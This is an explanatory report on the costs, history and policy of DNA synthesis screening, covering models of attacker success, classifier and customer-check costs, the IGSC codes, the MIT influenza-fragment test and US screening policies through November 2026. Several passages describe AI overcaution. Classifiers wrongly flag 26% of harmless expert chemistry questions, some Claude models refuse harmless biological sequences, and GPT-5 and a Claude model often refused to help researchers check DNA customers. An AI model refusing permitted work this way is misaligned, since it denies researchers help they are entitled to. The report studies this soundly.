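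IFP opposes such lists because they also show attackers which companies to avoid. It wants policies to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that attackers cannot easily tell which provider might let an order through. But according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explanation of the November 2026 US policy for research institutions, HHS and the Department of Agriculture will maintain a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". Monrad and colleagues welcomed the policy the day after its release as "a big step" towards their goals. In the same post, they repeated their call for strategic ambiguity but did not discuss the list.

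How much a public list of screening providers helps attackers depends on how many unlisted providers also screen. If 80 of 100 providers screen, with e at 90% and r at 50% as before, an attacker choosing among all 100 succeeds 44% of the time. If the list includes 60 of the 80, then 20 of the 40 unlisted providers also screen, and an attacker who avoids the list succeeds 71% of the time. If the list includes all 80, that attacker always succeeds.

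The list may also be why so many companies screen. If only 30 of the 100 would have screened without it, attackers would have succeeded 84% of the time, so a list that led 60 listed and 20 unlisted companies to screen would be an improvement even against attackers who read it. The list hinders those attackers only if a larger share of unlisted companies screen than the share of the whole industry that did before. That is unlikely where the list brings in business, because companies that screen will want to be on it. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening under the new policy, and these are the companies most likely to stay off the list.

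Keeping the list private would not fully solve the problem. The Center for Health Security also told buyers they could ask a supplier for its declaration or look for it on the supplier's website. Companies that pay for screening want customers to know about it, so they often advertise it themselves.

IFP prefers to require screening by law. A list of compliant companies is of little use to an attacker if nearly every company is on it, and an attacker has to assume that any provider in a country with such a law may screen. But laws are public too, so an attacker can see which countries lack one. By IFP's count, the United States, China and the European Union have about 69% of the world's gene-length DNA providers. If all of those screened, along with 30% of providers elsewhere, worldwide coverage would be 78%, close to the target. An attacker choosing at random would succeed 46% of the time,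 but one who ordered only from countries without a law would succeed 84% of the time. IFP suggests using import controls to extend national rules beyond a country's borders. These would narrow this gap only if they also stopped parcels from foreign suppliers that do not screen.

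## What does screening cost a provider?

A provider spends extra on screening because it does not know how much checking is enough. This is on top of the software, staff time and lost orders counted in the earlier example. RAND notes a lack of structured data on DNA providers, so most figures for them come from models, small trials and interviews.

### Running the automated check

Checking a DNA sequence costs very little. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of £0.10 for an order longer than 200 letters. The estimate comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank where some of them work.

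Free software helps keep the cost low. Examples include SecureDNA, which checks orders automatically, and the Common Mechanism, from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) also lists the free tool SeqScreen Nano and several paid services, some of which handle all sequence and customer checks. IFP says that free tools can check thousands of DNA letters a second, and concludes that no DNA company can now credibly cite cost as a reason not to check sequences.

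An AI company's automated check is a larger expense, because running a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples from them, and trained classifiers on the examples to screen both prompts and answers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users.

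Anthropic has since found cheaper designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a large classifier. Together with other changes, this made the system about 40 times cheaper to run than a version that put every exchange through the large classifier. In January 2026, the company said that its classifiers against biological weapons made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million a year running its models would spend about $5 million of that on classifiers, and the amount would rise as it added users.

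### Paying people to review flags

Software flags only a small share of DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) tested a screening system called SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. SecureDNA flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%, while 96% of sequences matched nothing on its list of hazards. Many of the denied sequences seemed to be variants of one gene for one customer, so the paper estimates that SecureDNA would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. RAND asked compliance staff at companies that screen what share of orders they would expect to be flagged under new rules, and used a range of 0.5% to 4%.

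Most of the cost of screening comes from following up flagged orders. In CLTR's model, the customer check costs £73 per flagged order and the sequence check £0.53. Averaged over all gene-length orders, the customer check costs £0.95 per order, nine or ten times as much as the software.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do part of this work. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers' publications, patents and news reports, and paired each with a made-up order for a sequence of concern. Some of the researchers worked on the pathogens in question, some belonged to institutions on a US sanctions list, and some had no relevant background. The screener had to confirm that the customer worked where they claimed, that the institution worked in the life sciences, and that the customer's email domain belonged to the institution. The screener also searched sanctions lists and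 looked for earlier work that would explain the order.

Two of the co-authors did this by hand, averaging 15.6 minutes per customer. That comes to $14.04 at $54 an hour, a rate estimated from advertised customer service pay at a large DNA company. Five AI models did the same job with web search, both with and without direct access to publication and sanctions databases. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, gathered the information for $0.10. A person then needed a little over a minute to read its report and decide what to do, which cost $1.08 and brought the total to $1.18. The model made the right choice on 90.2% of the checks and the humans on 89.0%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful with 41 profiles.

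The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The researchers refined the models' instructions repeatedly but gave the two human screeners no special training, and the lead author, who graded the answers, could often tell who had written them. One of the researchers works for Aclid, which sells screening software. Every customer in the comparison also had a public record, which many students and technicians do not. In a separate test with an invented customer, eight of the ten AI set-ups confused a fake institution with a real Belgian company that had a similar web address. The researchers want a person to keep making the final decision, and a minute of that person's time already accounts for more than 90% of the $1.18 cost.

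IFP compares these costs with a typical price of $70 to $210 for a gene-length order. If every order needed a new check, checking by hand would cost about 7% to 20% of the price, and checking with AI 0.6% to 1.7%. But the study priced the follow-up on flagged orders, and most orders are never flagged, so the average cost per order is far lower, as the table shows. The table includes RAND's assumption of €100 per flagged order and the $20 that RAND says some companies cite.

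| Cost of reviewing one flagged order | Average per order if 0.5% are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 4% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.18, with AI (Acelas and colleagues) | Under $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| $14.04, by hand (Acelas and colleagues) | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.56 |
| $20, cited by some companies (RAND) | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| €100, assumed in a model (RAND) | €0.50 | €1.00 | €4.00 |

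RAND adapted CLTR's model, so its €100 and CLTR's £73 are not independent estimates. RAND calls the €100 conservative. The $14.04, by contrast, is likely too low for a difficult case. It excludes the cost of setting up the process and of any work after the screener decides to ask the customer for documents, such as writing to the customer and reading the reply.

None of these figures covers the identity check that every new customer needs. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes that check as labour-intensive and inconsistent from one provider to the next. When a customer's name matches one on a sanctions list, someone has to work out whether the match is real, because many people share names and spellings vary when the original is not in the Latin alphabet.

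As DNA gets cheaper, this labour takes up a larger share of the price. IFP reports that the genetic material for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Reviewing a customer takes as long for a cheap gene as for an expensive one, so if the price of a $200 gene fell to $20, a $14.04 review would go from 7% of the price to 70%. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that people who commented on the US government's screening guidance had already noticed this effect, and IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* makes the same point. Thinner profits also make it harder for a company that screens to absorb the cost when a competitor doesn't screen.

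### Delays and lost customers

RAND estimates that DNA companies now reject fewer than one order in 100,000 after screening. It expects them to become more cautious if screening becomes a legal matter, and to wrongly refuse between 0.01% and 0.11% of orders. That would cost the invented company, which makes $50 on each order, between half a cent and 6 cents per order. The earlier example assumed a loss of 0.5% of good orders, which looks high for outright refusals.

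Delaying orders may cost a provider more than refusing them. RAND expects companies to release 95% to 99% of flagged orders after review, so nearly all the customers who wait are honest. EBRC reports that short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and a one-day wait for review would double that time. A customer who gives up may also take later orders elsewhere, including the many that would never have been flagged. These studies did not measure how often that happens.

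Customers whose work or workplace is unusual are the most likely to wait. Carter and colleagues, two of whom work at IBBIS, learned this while writing free forms that DNA companies can use to check customers. Providers told them that researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which a standard check treats as a warning sign. In an early version of the form, every established institution was expected to have a biosafety officer sign off on orders of concern, until IBBIS heard that some highly reputable laboratories have no such process. Some providers disliked the word "legitimacy" on the form because they feared it would offend customers.

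AI companies refuse requests far more often than DNA companies refuse orders. However, a refused AI user loses only an answer and can try rewording the question, while a refused DNA customer loses a week's work. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%.

Screening wrongly flags specialist questions much more often than these averages suggest. *Constitutional Classifiers* also tested its system on harmless chemistry questions from two standard tests. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad exam that runs from school to professional level, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which experts wrote to be hard even for graduate students. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while stopping attacks equally well. A company can therefore avoid some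 false positives by spending more on computing, but one that saves money with a smaller classifier may frustrate more chemists.

Biologists face the same problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested AI models on biological sequences and found that, among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A user's chance of a refusal can therefore depend heavily on which of a company's models they choose. Acelas and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their study because the models often refused to help check customers ordering DNA, citing biosecurity concerns.

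Computer security has a similar difficulty, since someone testing their own employer's defences may ask for the same code as an intruder. If legitimate specialists pay for more use than the average customer, an AI company that loses them could lose a larger share of its revenue than of its customers. A refusal rate for all traffic is a poor measure of that loss, because most users never ask for anything close to what the company refuses.

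### Not knowing how much is enough

Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough". Companies did not know how much to invest or whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists spent staff time finding out which sequences a supplier would flag and which documents it would accept. People developing new screening tools said that uncertainty about future rules made it harder to raise money.

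IFP points out that a company loses honest customers if it screens too cautiously and risks penalties under later laws if it screens too permissively. Carter and colleagues compared four sets of rules and guidance from 2024 and found that they broadly agree on what to check, but not on how much checking is enough. It remains unclear whether a working email address is enough to identify someone who orders harmless DNA, whether a company should ever ship to a home, and how a new firm can show that it needs a dangerous sequence. Customers often answer "research purposes" when providers ask what the DNA is for.

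Many commenters on the US guidance instead said the largest cost was manually reviewing false positives, because it takes expert staff. Most did not describe the guidance as an undue burden. Their comments are older than the interviews, and neither source gives amounts for the costs it ranks. Hovde and colleagues do not say how many people they interviewed. They also argue for a legal requirement to screen, which would help address a complaint they report.

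The two answers may describe much the same expense. A reviewer who has no rule for when to stop will keep looking, or will ask for one more document to be safe. The AI study offers a little evidence that clearer rules would help. Acelas and colleagues examined 126 mistakes by people and models, and the largest group, 40%, came from screeners departing from the study's criteria. Most of these involved a few recurring situations, such as a reputable Chinese researcher with a personal email address, which the criteria did not always cover directly. Acelas and colleagues expect that explicit guidance on those situations would prevent many of the errors.

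A law requiring screening could remove some uncertainty and still raise costs. RAND assumes that under such a requirement, legal review, monitoring and lost productivity would add between one and three times the direct cost of the checks. It based this range on Canadian research on regulation in general, so the range may not fit DNA companies well. A clear technical standard would reduce the guesswork whether or not a law required it. IFP reports that an industry-backed group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk for regulators to adopt.

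### Which costs shrink, and who is left with them

The cost of setting up the checks is largely fixed, so the cost per order falls as the number of orders rises. A company has to connect the software to its ordering system, write procedures and train staff whether it fills a thousand orders a year or a hundred thousand. A hypothetical cost of $50,000 a year would add $50 to each order at the smaller company and 50 cents at the larger one. Free software and forms reduce the cost for both, but save the smaller company more per order.

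Sharing the results of customer checks could save providers more than sharing software. A researcher who buys from three companies has to satisfy each of them separately. SecureDNA lets an approved researcher attach a digital token, protected by a hardware key, to an order. The token lists hazards that the system then doesn't block. IFP proposes a credential that researchers could use with many DNA companies and AI platforms. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the US government securely share its list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens. Each approach would replace repeated checks with a single one, though a stolen or wrongly issued credential would work with every provider that accepts it.

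As a provider grows, the cost of judging each hard case falls much less. A company with ten times as many orders has roughly ten times as many flags. AI can shorten each review, but as long as a person makes the decision, each flag has a minimum cost. An AI company's classifiers have to process every request, so their running cost falls through better design rather than growth. Developing and testing them is a fixed cost, which a small AI company has to spread over fewer users unless it can use someone else's classifiers.

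Whether screening burdens small DNA companies more than large ones depends on what they sell. IFP says that customer checks took enough labour to deter smaller providers from screening at all. But Hovde and colleagues found that many small companies make long or difficult sequences at high prices and work closely with their customers on each design. These companies learn who the customer is and what the DNA is for as part of their normal work, and screening is a small part of their costs. The burden probably falls hardest on a small company that sells cheap, standard DNA online to people it never speaks to. RAND, which interviewed only three providers, could not fully separate the costs of small and large firms.

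Lower costs alone may not persuade such a company to start. CLTR's figures for the two checks add up to £1.05 per order, but the invented company in the earlier example could expect to save only 5 cents. Even the £0.10 sequence check costs more than that. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the developers of an AI tool for checking DNA customers wrote that they did not expect companies without meaningful customer checks to adopt them even if the cost fell significantly. They mainly aimed to make it easier to pass rules that would require or reward the checks.

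## Why did gene synthesis companies start screening voluntarily, and how far did it get?

Several DNA companies started screening without being made to, years before any government published guidance on it, although judging by those figures, none would have.

Blue Heron Biotechnology, near Seattle, was among the first gene synthesis companies to screen voluntarily. At first it checked only who its customers were, according to *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 account of the industry in Issues in Science and Technology. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, it also began comparing orders with the genomes of known pathogens. By the mid-2000s, many American and European suppliers screened orders, each in its own way, but a few refused to screen.

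### Two rival codes

Two events soon gave the companies reasons to agree on a common screening method. In 2004, the US Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the law arguably also covered the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that they could abet a serious crime by filling an innocent order. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece was only 78 letters long, out of a genome of about 185,000, but the story led to calls for stricter regulation.

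That summer Blue Heron, Geneart of Germany and five other companies formed an association to harmonise their checks. They wanted to make misuse less likely and to lobby for clear rules so that they would not face more laws like the one on smallpox. They and the FBI set up a way to report suspicious orders, but the association relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

In April 2007, five German firms founded a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they had drafted a code of conduct. Under the draft, software would flag an order, a molecular biologist or similar expert would assess the match, and the company would fill the order only after people verified that the customer was legitimate. The expert review was the expensive step, especially relative to falling DNA prices.

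In mid-2009, the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, Geneart and California's DNA2.0, proposed screening orders without an expert. Software would compare each order with a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, and nobody would have to investigate near matches. This was quicker and cheaper but less thorough. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Nature* that the industry now had "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" (excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands*). He thought one company with a lower standard could lead the rest to lower theirs. A competitor that kept paying for experts would have to charge more or deliver later. Maurer had himself helped to formulate the IASB code, according to Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*.

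The automated standard met resistance because it was weaker than the screening many companies already did. Its sponsors had dropped it by September, so the race did not happen. The IASB finished its code in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009, and its five members and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon adopted it. Geneart and Blue Heron told Lok that their own screening differed little from the code, but neither signed, because they objected to leaving technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. Blue Heron's chief scientist, John Mulligan, said that companies might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing."

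Mulligan was in a position to know. DNA2.0 and Geneart had been meeting privately with other large suppliers, and on 19 November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had its own screening protocol. The protocol requires members to compare every order with public sequence databases and a list of regulated pathogens. A human expert must review any apparent pathogen or toxin, a step DNA2.0 and Geneart had tried to drop a few months before the announcement. Members also check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years, the period within which US prosecutors can bring charges.

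Issues in Science and Technology found the IASB and IGSC codes very similar in substance. They differed mainly in who controlled them. Any firm could help write the IASB code, while the largest suppliers wrote the IGSC code in secret and only IGSC members would have a say in later changes. Smaller firms worried that the IGSC would ignore their interests.

Eight days after the IGSC's announcement, the US government published draft guidelines that any company could use to justify doing less. The draft also called for customer checks, but its DNA test would flag a sequence only if the closest match was to a pathogen or toxin on the government's lists. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that favoured cheap screening would adopt this method and that others would follow to stay competitive. But DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA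 Order Screening, Revisited*, found that the consortium's procedures still went further than the government's guidance seven years after that guidance became final.

### What the companies stood to gain

Both codes mostly described what their signatories already did, so signing required little change. It is harder to explain why these companies had started screening, and why the two largest gave up a cheaper method. Hopkins attributes early screening to concerns about misuse, reputation and regulation. Nobody has separated these motives, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

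The IASB hoped customers would favor firms that screened. It planned a seal of approval that firms could display on their websites. Big drug companies were unlikely to trust a seal alone, so the association also planned yearly certification and considered sending fake orders to check whether firms were screening. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported that the drug company AstraZeneca supported the code. Generay's quick signature also makes sense for a Chinese firm that wanted Western customers. In the invented example, buyers with about 4.4% of orders could make screening pay, so a few drug companies might have been enough. But these accounts describe customers who approved of screening, not customers who left a supplier over it. *Nature*'s editors wrote at the time that it was "just a hope" that customers would put economic pressure on companies that did not comply.

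Reputation is a somewhat better-supported motive. Geneart's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, said at the IGSC's launch that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record." The quote comes from the founders' press release, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Companies don't admit to bad motives in press releases, but the founders' size makes the claim believable. Five companies with 80% of the market would hold 16% each on average. If an attack would cost the industry $2 billion in lost business, as in the invented example, a company with a 16% share would save $3.20 per order by keeping attackers away, which is more than the $2.25 that checking costs. This assumes that refused attackers give up, which is more likely if the other four large companies would refuse them too.

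Companies also worried about legal liability, which the smallpox law had shown could be serious. DiEuliis and colleagues write that suppliers formed the consortium while they were uncertain about their liability if someone linked their products to a biological weapon.

Expected regulation best explains the timing. A federal advisory board had recommended in December 2006 that the government require screening, and a working group had been considering guidelines since June 2007. At the IASB's meeting in Cambridge, an official said a draft would come out by the end of the year. A company already using a protocol could show the government what was practical and had a better chance of seeing its own methods in the official rules. Epstein and colleagues say the industry acted at least partly to ensure that any American requirements would be well reasoned.

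Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent a law, fits only partly. The founders of the 2006 association wanted to avoid bad laws but also wanted robust regulation in place before anything went wrong. Markus Fischer, the IASB code's chief architect, expected legislation to supplement the code once the field matured.

### Most of the sales, few of the companies

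The IGSC's founders said in 2009 that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported this as 80% of all synthesized genes, and Issues in Science and Technology as more than 80% of the global market. Capacity is what a company could make, which can differ from what it makes or sells. By 2017 the consortium had 11 members, and DiEuliis and colleagues again put its share at 80% of the market. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) attributed the figure to the consortium and noted that the share of commercial DNA that companies screen was unknown. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gives the consortium's share only as "a majority" of the market.

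The reported share has stayed at 80% while the membership has more than doubled, so people have probably been repeating an estimate without measuring it again. It may still be roughly right, because large companies have kept joining, including BGI in China and Bioneer in South Korea.

IBBIS, the non-profit behind the free Common Mechanism software, maps DNA providers around the world. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, less than 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. A company that advertises screening may do it badly, and some companies may screen without advertising it. But researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the providers they used did little or no screening, which suggests that a company that doesn't mention screening often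 doesn't do any.

Both figures can be correct. If the 69 companies included all the largest and sold 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, while more than 630 others sold the rest, most orders would go through screening even though most companies did not screen.

Which figure matters depends on how an attacker chooses a supplier. An attacker who goes to a well-known supplier, as most customers do, will usually be screened, while one who picks from a list of all the world's providers usually won't be. If, as before, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of refused attackers stop for good, then in the simplified model an attacker who chose suppliers in proportion to their sales would eventually succeed 44% of the time, and one who gave every company an equal chance would succeed 95% of the time. On the map's figures, the industry is also very far from IFP's target of more than 80%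 of companies screening, although that target covers only gene-length DNA and the two may not count the same firms.

### How well do the companies that screen do it?

Much of what outsiders know about companies' screening comes from asking them. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics institute, found that voluntary compliance with the government's guidance was pervasive. Kane and Parker later interviewed 18 companies, which said they treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until their checks showed otherwise. But the companies varied in how sensitive their checks were and how they evaluated them, and Kane and Parker attributed this to a lack of standardised oversight. Companies that agree to discuss biosecurity with researchers are likely to be among the more careful.

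In 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues listed several basic facts that nobody knew, including how many orders companies flagged, how many they referred to the authorities, and what kinds of companies did not screen. The SecureDNA trial has since provided some information on how many orders are flagged, and the IBBIS map has begun to show what kinds of companies do not screen.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 companies by ordering fragments of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Of the 38, 36 shipped the fragments. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* reports the team's conclusion that nearly all the screening then in use had failed. One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, founded the SecureDNA Foundation,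 so he had an interest in showing that existing checks were inadequate, though that does not change what the companies shipped.

Consortium membership made no visible difference. Twelve of the 13 IGSC members in the test shipped the fragments, as did 24 of the 25 other companies.

The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the IGSC is right about what the companies knew, the test shows what a customer with respectable connections could obtain, and a customer without them might have had more trouble.

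The IGSC's second point is less reassuring than it sounds. If 12 members followed the protocol and still shipped the fragments, the protocol allowed it, and persuading more companies to join would not have stopped the order. In the simplified model, the number of companies that screen hardly matters if they catch only two dangerous orders in 38. That catch rate applies only to orders like MIT's. The test did not measure how often companies catch plain orders for the same genome, which Epstein and colleagues note should be flagged under current rules. Later tests reportedly support the team's general conclusion, but they are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge them.

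Companies have worked together to fix a weakness in screening. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, IDT, Twist Bioscience and other organisations reported that AI could help design harmful proteins that some screening tools missed. They helped develop a software update that flagged 97% of the dangerous sequences in a second trial. But the update only helps at companies that install it, and most providers have no visible screening.

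### Why the others hold back

Blue Heron's experience shows how little a company sees in return for screening. By 2010 its checks had flagged many pathogen sequences but had never found a malicious customer. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, a haemorrhagic fever virus that scientists had discovered only the year before. Blue Heron reviewed the order carefully, decided it was legitimate and filled it.

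No attack with synthetic DNA is known so far, so as far as anyone can tell, a company that had never screened would have done just as well for less money. Companies have even less incentive to screen because tracing is poor and the benefits go mostly to outsiders. The lack of attacks may not last, though. Hovde and colleagues cite Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people now have the skills to assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and they warn that the number could rise dramatically.

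Companies can also win business by screening little or not at all. Zakaria and colleagues point out that these companies can charge less, deliver sooner and ask for less paperwork, which attracts customers whose orders other companies might question.

In many countries, though, nobody has asked companies to screen. Zakaria and colleagues find that providers that don't screen often have no objection to screening. Their governments have no policy on it, and a company without biosecurity staff may not know which of several overlapping international frameworks to start with. The paper warns that guidance written for the most advanced companies can make this worse, because a beginner may conclude that the standard is out of reach and do nothing. Even a company that found a suspicious order might have nowhere to report it. The FBI takes such reports in the United States, but DiEuliis and colleagues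 note that many countries have no suitable authority.

Some people also consider screening largely performative, according to Epstein and colleagues, because research institutions and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That argument is weakest for the customers who most worry biosecurity experts, since an attacker doesn't have to work in a supervised laboratory.

### Why companies that screen ask for a law

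The IGSC can set rules for its members but has no power over companies that don't join, so companies that pay for screening have turned to governments. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo, another American biotechnology company, have endorsed bills on screening, including one introduced in the Senate in January 2026 that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States. Hopkins says industries rarely support requirements on themselves.

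A law would make cheaper competitors pay for checks too, and it would help protect the reputation that all DNA companies share. Some supporters also expect it to give companies some protection from liability. Epstein and colleagues explain that if the law defined adequate care, companies that met the definition would have this protection. This would matter most to large companies, because they have the most to lose in court.

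In an open letter of June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), researchers, technologists and former officials ask Congress to make screening mandatory and note that many of the largest providers already do it voluntarily. They also want companies to keep records of what they make, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the checks. In the company's inequality, better records would raise t, the chance of tracing an attack to its supplier, and so give careless companies a little more to lose.

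Large companies may also like a law because they can comply more easily than small ones. Hopkins warns that rules could entrench the biggest providers, and suggests clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small firms don't have to build their own systems. The small firms that complained about the IGSC's closed meetings in 2009 had a similar fear.

Support for a law in general does not guarantee support for a particular bill. In 2021, a Maryland bill would have required DNA providers to obtain a certificate, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for operating without one. The invented company could have faced penalties of up to $365,000 a year, well above the $220,000 it saves by not checking. The Maryland Tech Council, which represents the state's technology companies, opposed the bill, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork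 of state laws. The bill failed within two months.

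## What happens when buyers or governments make DNA screening a condition?

A large buyer can get suppliers to screen without a new law by refusing to buy from those that don't. Buyers can put this pressure even on companies outside the IGSC, over which the IGSC has no power. The US federal government funds much academic biology through grants, and since 2024 it has used those grants to influence where researchers buy their DNA.

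### How a condition changes a supplier's sums

For the invented DNA company, screening cost $2.20 more per order than it gained the company. Now suppose that researchers on federal grants place 30% of its orders and may buy only from suppliers that screen. The company makes $50 on each order, so not screening would lose it an average of $15 per order, nearly seven times what screening costs. It would then have a financial reason to screen, however likely an attack is.

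How much safety improves depends partly on whether the company has to screen every buyer or only those the condition covers. If it can screen only the grant holders, it keeps the whole $15 and saves about $154,000 a year on the other 70% of its 100,000 orders. It would then screen everyone only if separating grant holders from other customers cost more than that saving. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be working on a federal grant, so the unscreened orders would be the more worrying ones.

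The condition also has to require proof, because a company that only has to state that it screens can keep the $15 without spending anything. Suppose that inspectors test suppliers, and that a supplier that fails loses its federally funded customers for a year. Those customers bring the invented company $1.5 million in annual profit, while skipping the checks saves it $220,000. A 15% chance of failing a test each year would be enough to make screening cheaper, since the expected loss would be $225,000.

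A screening condition has little effect on a company that sells mostly to buyers the condition doesn't cover. If grant holders placed only 3% of its orders, the company would lose $1.50 per order by ignoring the condition, which is less than the $2.20 it would save by not screening.

### A framework that took suppliers at their word

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set the first such condition in April 2024. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), OSTP told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the rules too. Agencies had 180 days to act, but parts of the framework did not take effect until 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing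 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

A supplier qualified by attesting, usually on its own website, that it complied with the screening rules. It had to check every 200-letter stretch of DNA, and stricter rules were due in October 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software and were to apply NIST's standards where these existed.

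Nine days after the framework began to take effect, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace it. ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office, told readers of its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to wait for the new version. The order also directed OSTP to add ways of enforcing the rules, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

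The replacement came out 15 months after the order's deadline. Until then, a supplier deciding whether to buy better software knew that the rules would change but not how. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this problem in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). The group argued that funding conditions would quickly spread screening through the market, but that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the incentive unless Congress wrote the condition into law.

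### What the November 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) came out on 5 November 2026. It applies to organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers".

NTI says that to qualify, a supplier must send orders of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years, as IGSC members already do. CITI Program says that providers, manufacturers and resellers can meet the requirements jointly, so a small DNA company can rely on an outside screening service.

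NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and run realistic tests of screeners and suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, a company could truthfully attest that it screened even if its screening was poor. The MIT test had already shown that companies with screening could still ship fragments of a dangerous virus. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030, and NIST's tests could measure how close the industry is to that goal.

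A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but the new policy also controls what they make.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A buyer that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

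These penalties are so much larger than anything a buyer could save that even a free gene would not be worth the risk to a university's grants. An individual researcher may not think about that risk when ordering, but the university has good reason to block purchases from uncertified suppliers.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so they will be fully in force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the MIT test, also welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

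### Whom it leaves out

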